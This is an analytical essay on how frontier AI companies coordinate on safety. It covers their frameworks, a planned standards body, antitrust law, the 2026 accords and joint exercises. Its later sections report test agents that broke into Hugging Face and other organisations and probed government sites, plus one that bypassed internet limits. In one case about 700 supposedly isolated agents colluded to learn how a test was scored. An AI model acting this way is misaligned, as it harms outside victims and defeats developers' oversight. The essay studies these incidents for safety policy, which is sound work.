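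The companies' published safety policies are a rough substitute. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company typically names levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and promises stronger protection once a model reaches one. This includes guarding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Many companies also describe conditions in which they would halt a release or further development.

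METR also notes important differences. Nvidia and Cohere pay more attention than the other companies to risks in particular uses, and xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

Pathfinder's formula can give a rough measure of how much the companies' lists of dangers overlap. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered similar dangers and added harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The two lists share three of five distinct items, so they would score 0.6. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would score 0.67 with OpenAI's and 0.4 with Google DeepMind's.

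These scores are well above the soldiers' average of 0.20, but they overstate how much the companies agree because they are based on headings rather than the links between ideas. The policies are also similar partly because 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such documents and set thresholds in them.

The same word could mean different things in different companies' safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company could release a model with "High" capability once it had strong enough safeguards. Under Meta's, the company would hold back a model of "high" risk until it had reduced the risk to "moderate". The two companies might well have taken the same precautions, but a manager who heard only that a competitor's model was "High" wouldn't know whether to expect a release soon.

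OpenAI's framework also allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce its decision. A rival trying to predict what OpenAI would do therefore had to know what OpenAI thought of every other developer. Such a condition may be sensible for one company, but if several adopt it, one careless release could lead them all to relax their safeguards.

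### The planned standards body

A common standard could remove some of these differences. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

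According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies plan to create a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and the approval of outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce the rules. Reports differ on how far the plan has got, but the body doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

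The three companies modeled their body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry. But FINRA gets its power from the government. The law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong, the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. Stan reports that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but gave up when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, their body could end up as weak as Responsible Care.

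An agreement without penalties could still be useful if it produced a common incident form, like the ones Grinnell gave his collectors. But a small company that had no part in designing the form might be less willing to use it.

### Whether competition law stands in the way

American competition law forbids companies to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts generally treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge other kinds of cooperation, including most exchanges of information, by their effects. Telling competitors about a jailbreak is therefore fairly safe legally, while an agreement between competitors to train more slowly could look like a cartel.

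This distinction explains much of the dispute between the two companies that most publicly favour cooperation. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to hold back the most advanced systems until safety research caught up, and proposed an antitrust waiver so that they could coordinate. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company saw no need for a waiver. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, quotes him as saying that the three companies had been talking for several weeks, and that airlines and other industries had long cooperated on safety.

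Both could be right, because they may have had different agreements in mind. According to Asianet Newsable, the talks that Lehane described seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown. Airlines pool flight data freely, which makes them a good precedent for cooperation on safety. They are a poor precedent for a joint slowdown because agreeing to fly fewer planes would break the law.

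Companies can also slow down without an agreement. If Alder publicly pauses and Birch independently decides to do the same, courts don't usually treat the matching behaviour alone as illegal. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other this way, by watching and responding. Announcing the plan in advance is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used an investor call to signal terms for ending a price war with its only rival. A chief executive who says publicly that his company will slow down if others do is making a similar offer, though for a better reason.

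Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill by mid-September. Bloomberg thought it unlikely that any of the AI proposals then before Congress would pass in 2026. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so the exemption has a better chance than most if it stays in the final text.

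Even then, it would protect exchanges of information but would not change the legal position of a joint slowdown. The companies' largest legal risk concerns pace, and judging by the formal models, pace is also where they most need to know what to expect of each other.

The Forum has asked for less than a waiver. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and wrote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Companies that jointly decide which customers are copying their models, and then block those customers, could be accused of a boycott. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem, but in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. OpenAI thinks no waiver is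 necessary, but it belongs to the Forum, and its lawyers may still find the law unclear.

Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objects for another reason. It fears that an exemption would let the leading companies write the rules for everyone. The danger is real, since requiring many tests before each release costs a large company a small part of its budget but might keep a small company out of the market. But the leading companies know more about the most capable models than anyone else, so rules written without them would probably be worse.

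The objection also bears on shared mental models. Cohere's policy was one of two that METR singled out for emphasising risks in particular uses. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decide what counts as a danger, other companies may adopt their vocabulary without believing in it, as many members of Responsible Care seem to have done. Government oversight, which the three companies originally wanted, would have given smaller developers somewhere to complain.

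### The White House accord

The American government has preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

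The signatories met members of the government's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce by then how it will monitor whether its models are aligned and prevent them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

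The dates make the accord easier to judge, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. Companies have four weeks to hire one, which suggests either that they had already started or that the auditors' first reports will contain little detail.

Under these milestones, each company sets its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they apply common accounting rules, so investors can compare the results. Until AI auditors have common standards, two companies with identical controls could receive different verdicts. The White House statement does not mention signatories exchanging findings.

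The accord may improve the government's understanding more than the companies' understanding of each other. Many developers already had voluntary channels to the government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Yet Meserole told Congress that officials had paid too little attention to how fast models were improving at cyberattacks. He argued that the improvement had been predictable. Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that models would score 87 per cent on a software engineering test in early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93 per cent.

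Meserole speaks for the industry, which has an interest in presenting its newest models as unsurprising. One accurate forecast of coding scores doesn't show that anyone predicted what Mythos could do to real networks. But he plausibly explains how officials with access to a company's information can still have an outdated mental model. Somebody has to interpret the information for them, and a board committee that meets by the end of January won't do that.

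### The Paris call

European governments sought a broader agreement. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, researchers and executives, many of them by video, and several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at the meeting. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for testing tools and results. If they do, outsiders could compare companies much more easily, and developers would have a boundary object like the museum's collection.

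The promises are weaker on matters the companies decide themselves. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing practices, so a company that admits few evaluators now could continue to do so. They also promise to build mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training or internal use, but have not agreed on a level of danger at which a company must use them. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks teeth.

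The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including between AI companies. They will explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". A common severity scale, like the one Alder, Birch and their government used in the invented case, is therefore still an idea to be studied.

The governments have published different versions of the declaration. In the Dutch text and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out verification, perhaps because Canada posted an earlier draft. The lists of signatories differ too. Canada named six governments and ten companies and noted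 that it was still updating the list. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. These differences are probably clerical, but verification is where rivals most need to know what the others have promised.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it is unclear how well the commitments can work without the two countries that lead the AI race. Google's absence also weakens the idea of comparable test results, since it is one of the few companies with models as capable as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

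Put side by side, the memberships overlap surprisingly little:

| | Frontier Model Forum | Founder of the planned standards body | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
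| Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese developers | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four arrangements, so each has the most opportunities to learn how the other thinks. xAI trains some of the most capable models but belongs to neither arrangement in which companies would deal directly with each other. In a race between five or six developers, mutual understanding between two of them may not be enough for either to slow down.

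### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two sides were due to hold another exchange by November.

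The difference in names may reflect more than translation. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field, and a government that puts the word in the title of its talks seems to expect such systems. By Donnellon and colleagues' reasoning, two governments can hold the same meeting for different reasons. Different expectations hardly matter for a telephone line, since the American and Soviet governments opened their hotline without agreeing on much else. They would matter for a pause, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has less reason to stop building towards it.

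People using an incident channel also need to know what to report on it. The American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and a list of forbidden acts, and met each year to review that year's cases. Officials using the AI channel will need something similar to recognise what the other country considers an incident.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of joint research between rivals. Such work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the other side a chance to do harm, for example by tampering with shared software. How serious these risks are depends on the subject of the research, so the paper considers several subjects separately.

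Verification and protocols have been judged especially suitable for cooperation between rival countries. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping a promise, for example by confirming how much computing power a data centre has used without seeing the model it trained. Protocols are agreed procedures for handling AI safely. Neither requires a country to reveal much about its best models. Joint work on evaluations can be more sensitive, because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to contain some of the knowledge it tests for.

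This is a judgment about technical risks, and it doesn't show that either government is willing. It fits the theories of coordination, which gave procedures the most support. Research on verification is particularly attractive because neither side would trust a tool the other had built alone. Both would have a reason to examine any tool closely, and their engineers would learn something about how their counterparts think by doing so.

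### Evaluators inside the companies

Verification within a single country could begin with independent evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei also proposed that AI companies give them permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. Outside researchers now usually test a model for a limited time, through access that the company controls, and may have to sign confidentiality terms before they start.

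An evaluator who works inside a company could see an unreleased model long before competitors do, and see whether managers follow their own safety policy. This would address two weaknesses of the other arrangements, by shortening the delay that determines whether joint restraint is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, and by making a company's silence about a test more informative, since it couldn't so easily hide a bad result by implying it had never run the test.

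Rules on what an evaluator may tell others are as important as rules on what it may see. In the earlier example, Alder, Birch and Cedar each wrongly blamed a different cause for the same misbehaviour. If one organisation had staff at all three companies, those staff could combine the clues and work out that the shared training method was responsible, without any company having to show anything to a competitor. MITRE plays a similar part for airlines when it analyses their pooled flight data.

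Under ordinary confidentiality terms, though, each evaluator could report only to the company that had let them in, so nobody could combine the clues. As a compromise, the companies could let evaluators pass on corrections but not evidence. Alder would learn that its explanation was wrong without learning what Birch had found. In Toma and Butera's experiments, groups succeeded mainly when somebody ruled out a wrong suspect, so a correction may be the most useful thing to share. Alder could still guess from the correction that a competitor had seen the same problem.

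The companies would also have to trust evaluators who knew several companies' secrets at once. Spies and recruiters would find these evaluators valuable, and a company that disliked a report could end their access. The utilities partly solved this problem by lending their own staff to INPO's inspection teams, so that each company's staff both carried out inspections and underwent them. AI companies could do the same only if they let a competitor's engineers look at unreleased models, and in the 2025 exercise OpenAI and Anthropic examined only models that were already on sale.

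## Joint exercises and the AI incidents of 2026

AI companies can rehearse emergencies together even if they can't see each other's unreleased models. Shared practice helped turn the Singapore soldiers into teams. AI companies have rehearsed much less than the soldiers did, and seldom with their competitors. In July 2026 some of them faced a real emergency that was unlike the ones they had practised.

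### Two exercises on attacks against AI systems

In June 2024, CISA, the US agency that helps defend computer networks and infrastructure, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to an invented emergency without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists from government and industry took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia.

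The participants came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and several security firms, and from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. CISA's list doesn't name Anthropic, Google or Meta, though it ends with "other leading technology firms", which could include them. Many of the named companies sell to each other, and only a few compete to build the most capable models.

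CISA described the scenario as a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and did not release details at the time. An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security firm that took part, described it as simulating the compromise of a critical AI system. So the participants practised responding to an attack on an AI system, which is a different problem from responding to an attack by one.

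A second exercise followed later in 2024, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the two exercises were meant to explore what information the parties could share about an AI incident, examine how companies respond when one unfolds in several stages, find weaknesses in everyone's plans, and assess what governments and companies need from each other. At the second exercise, participants tried out a draft of the playbook that CISA published in January 2025. The playbook is a voluntary guide to what a company can usefully report about an incident and what CISA will do with the report.

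The most concrete result of the first exercise was a better list of contacts. Clayton Romans, an official in the CISA unit that ran it, said it helped the agency learn whom to call at each company and helped the companies learn whom to call in the government (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*). This knowledge is the simplest form of transactive memory. It probably fades unless somebody keeps it up to date, because security staff change jobs.

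The participants still disagreed about the problem after four hours in the same room. Some told Axios that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack. A user called josephtlucas, who appears to have taken part, had the opposite impression, writing in *Thoughts* that AI is a technique and that existing security procedures are robust enough to handle it. This disagreement fits what Cronin and Weingart call a representational gap.

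The same writer doubted that companies lack channels for sharing information. Companies may instead think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits. A group like the one in Reston includes a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and the company might gladly tell a supplier about a weakness it would hide from a competitor. The writer could imagine working with any of the participants in some situation, but found it hard to define a rule for sharing information with all of them at once.

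### Playing at a race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that transforms society, so its players have to deal with rivalry directly. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort on making AI more capable or safer. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some of their own secret afterwards.

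At the end, each team that deploys the most advanced kind of AI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. If careful research has given every team a 70 per cent chance of a safe roll, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent when one team deploys, 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7) when two do, and about 34 per cent when three do. Each team therefore has a selfish reason to care about its rivals' precautions.

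That reason seldom restrained anybody for long. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted what kept happening into twelve groups, and several of them bear on what rivals can know about each other:

- Spying and hacking were widespread, and in most games teams deceived others in private while condemning such behaviour in public.
- Companies spent much of their time convincing governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it in their own research until the end.
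- Blocs formed along national lines, and in quite a few games the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it.
- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it.

After teams make such an agreement, the facilitator may ask each one in secret whether it will comply. Cheating is easier if the teams have put little effort into verification. At least one team with a strong research programme usually cheats. Governments that waited until the last stage to negotiate, when time was short, usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. The best endings came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on thorough verification.

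In almost all the games, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the choice of waiting because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many players already knew and worried about the risks of AI. Some games included a pause at an earlier stage, and those games often avoided a catastrophe.

How much these games show about real companies is debatable. The designers wrote some of the results into the rules. AI advanced quickly and companies could race ahead unless a government acted early, so it is no surprise that governments kept falling behind. The three facilitators also helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then pooled their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these biases. Players also suffer no real harm if the game's world ends, and a team that defects on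 the last turn escapes punishment, though companies in a crunch period might expect to escape it too.

In 38 of the games, the players belonged to an existing group, such as a university course, a think tank or, in four cases, an AI company. This matters for the question of shared models because colleagues were pretending to be one another's rivals. The facilitators believe that the role-play gave players some insight into the motives and limits of governments and companies, and that many became humbler about planning. Players tended to worry about privacy and disinformation early in a game and about catastrophe by the end.

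They also noticed that people are poor at playing someone unlike themselves. Players, most of them from Europe and the United States, were often more comfortable in Western roles than Chinese ones, and even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. The teams that played the Chinese government usually took AI safety at least as seriously as the American teams did. This may be accurate, but the games rarely included anyone who could have corrected it. Someone who spends an afternoon playing a Chinese official may feel that they understand Beijing when they have mainly learned what their colleagues imagine about it.

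### Rehearsing alone

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely kind was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

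The companies seem to have held these rehearsals separately. OpenAI's spokesperson said its own teams hold exercises to discuss a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi doesn't mention a joint session. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays the same report and compares the planning to the continuity exercises that many large firms run, which are normally internal too.

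According to Curi, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress rather than on stopping an attack, because executives wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down, but would struggle because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download many capable models. If executives at several companies do share these expectations, they have quite similar mental models of the politics, but none of them could infer from this whether a competitor would switch off its models in the first hour of an attack, or whom it would warn.

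| | Who took part | Were rivals in the room? | What they practised | Did anyone measure learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 people from government and industry | A few | Response to an attack on an AI system | No published measure |
| CISA, later in 2024 | AI companies, infrastructure operators and officials | Unclear | Use of a draft playbook | No published measure |
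| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8 to 12 people who already belonged to one group | Rarely; colleagues played the rivals | A race to transformative AI | Facilitators' impressions; a survey was under way |
| Company rehearsals, 2026 | Each company's own staff | Apparently not | The aftermath of a disaster, especially in Congress | Unknown |

No published study compares what people understood before and after any of these exercises. Such a comparison would not be hard to make. Suppose four companies face an invented incident that requires five decisions, each with four possible answers. Every company privately writes down what it would do and predicts what the other three would do, making 15 predictions in all. The companies discuss the incident, then repeat the procedure with a new one. If one company gets 6 predictions right the first time and 11 the second, its accuracy has risen from 40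 to 73 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This would measure whether the companies had compatible expectations. Companies could still misreport what they would do, so the score would be most convincing if it were later compared with their behaviour in a real incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, and moved to contain them. This account comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

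Hugging Face knew about the attack before the developer knew that its system was responsible. The 2024 exercises had taught people whom to call, but that was little use to Hugging Face while it didn't know whose system had attacked it. Hugging Face also doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so warnings sent through the members' channel did not reach it directly.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that it had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. In one case, malicious software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By about 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

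In late September OpenAI reported more trouble and stopped much of its work with its most capable models. News agencies gave different reasons. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), said the trigger was an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot it was not supposed to reach. A rival company trying to learn what makes OpenAI stop could have drawn either conclusion from the news.

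| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have learned what |
|---|---|---|
| April onwards | Anthropic's models break into outside organisations during tests | Not established |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Not established |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public learns of the attack but not who carried it out |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI |
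| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three intrusions | The public, including rivals |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the Hugging Face attack | The public, including rivals |
| About 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident | The public, including rivals |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | OpenAI, which stops the training run |
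| By 25 September | OpenAI reports that incident and the probing of government sites | The public, including rivals |

OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack seven days after the attack ended, and the detailed reports appeared 37 days after that. The public did not hear of Anthropic's earliest intrusion for at least three months. During those periods, other developers running similar tests had no detailed public account to check their own arrangements against.

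### What the outside investigators added

METR and Redwood Research each investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR is the non-profit that had compared the companies' safety policies, and Redwood studies how to keep control of AI systems that may work against their developers. Both organisations and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would be scored, not to steal its answers.

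Before the investigation, the facts were divided much like the clues about a road accident in Toma and Butera's study. Hugging Face had the traces the intruders left on its systems, and OpenAI had records of the agents' messages to each other. METR could hardly have counted the messages or studied the agents' reasoning without those records. By publishing its findings, METR gave rivals facts they would otherwise have had to ask OpenAI for.

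Such an account, unlike an apology or a promise to do better, helps another developer search its own records for agents that communicate when they shouldn't. If the developer finds that its agents also look for the scoring method, it has reason to suspect how it sets up tests and not just one faulty model. As with Grinnell's forms, companies can also agree on a count more easily than on a verdict. Two companies can agree that 700 agents took part even if one calls this a security lapse and the other a loss of control.

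The finding about motives is less certain, because METR said only that it seemed to be the case and called its own investigation brief. Outside investigators also depend on the developer for evidence, so they can miss whatever it doesn't hand over. Three reports on one event are better than one, but all three rely at least partly on OpenAI's records. The investigators were also studying a single attack, and nobody had yet pooled several AI companies' records as MITRE does for airlines.

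Outsiders can sometimes assemble a case without a developer's help. Curi describes the security firm CrowdStrike's reconstruction of a campaign against South Korean financial organisations. A hacker from China allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Anyone who saw only that last request would have known little about the theft. An attacker who divides the work between competing companies' models creates a hidden profile, which the companies can solve only if they or somebody else can combine the evidence.

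### Guarded interests or ordinary delay

The staggered dates could mean that companies kept quiet to protect themselves. Hugging Face, the victim, spoke first. Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions two weeks later. By then, a company with similar incidents had more reason to admit them, because an admission does less damage when a competitor is already in worse trouble, and silence looks more suspicious once people know such incidents happen. Theorists of verifiable disclosure would expect this pattern.

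They could also mean that investigations take time. A company that believes its tests are sealed off from the internet has little reason to look for victims outside. News that another company's agents had got out would prompt its staff to search months of records. That search might take about ten days, the time between OpenAI's discovery and Anthropic's announcement. The company must then work out which organisations it has harmed, tell them, and give them a chance to repair their systems before it publishes anything that could help an attacker. Security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw for weeks or months to allow time for repairs.

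The second reading fits the events of July better. OpenAI took a week to trace an attack involving hundreds of agents, which isn't slow, and five weeks is quick for three separate reports. If Anthropic had known about its April intrusion for months and was waiting for a good moment to announce it, someone would eventually have to explain the delay to the organisations concerned, since disclosing the April date would obviously prompt them to ask about it.

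The delay in disclosing the probing of government sites is harder to excuse in this way. The probing happened during the summer, and by 20 July OpenAI had strong reason to examine everything its agents had been doing. The public learned of it in late September. OpenAI may have told the government much earlier, and officials may have wanted time to check their systems before the news became public. If OpenAI hadn't told them, the delay looks more like self-protection.

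Telling the two readings apart would require knowing when each company first learned of its incident and when it told its victims, its government and its competitors. A company that informed its victims at once and its rivals last was guarding its interests, or at least had no habit of thinking about its rivals' safety. One that informed everyone late probably found out late. European data protection law also counts from the date of discovery, giving an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator.

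The readings also overlap, because a lawyer who advises a client to say nothing is protecting the client's interests in the ordinary way. The companies had good reason to seek such advice. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum's warning that companies share less when sharing creates legal duties for them seems to apply here.

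A standard form, a deadline and a named person to call would help a company that is merely slow, and the CISA playbook and its exercises were meant to provide roughly that. But a company that hides what it knows will fill in the form late or leave out the important parts, and only an inspector who can see its records would make much difference.

### Stopping, in the game and in fact

The companies were more willing to hold back than the players of Intelligence Rising. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model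 had not reliably kept within its limits during internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The facilitators' evidence suggests that a player in the same position would have released it.

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the companies. The players had to choose on the last turn, with the whole prize at stake, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some weeks of work and one release in a race that continued. The companies had also just suffered public embarrassment, which no player had to fear.

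The two companies' pauses overlapped in August, but this is poor evidence that either was responding to the other. Each was dealing with its own failures, and each announced its pause publicly without setting conditions for competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm stops so that its rival will follow. A company that stops to repair its own tests shows its rivals only that it will halt when its own agents have caused a scandal, not what it would do if a rival's agents caused one.
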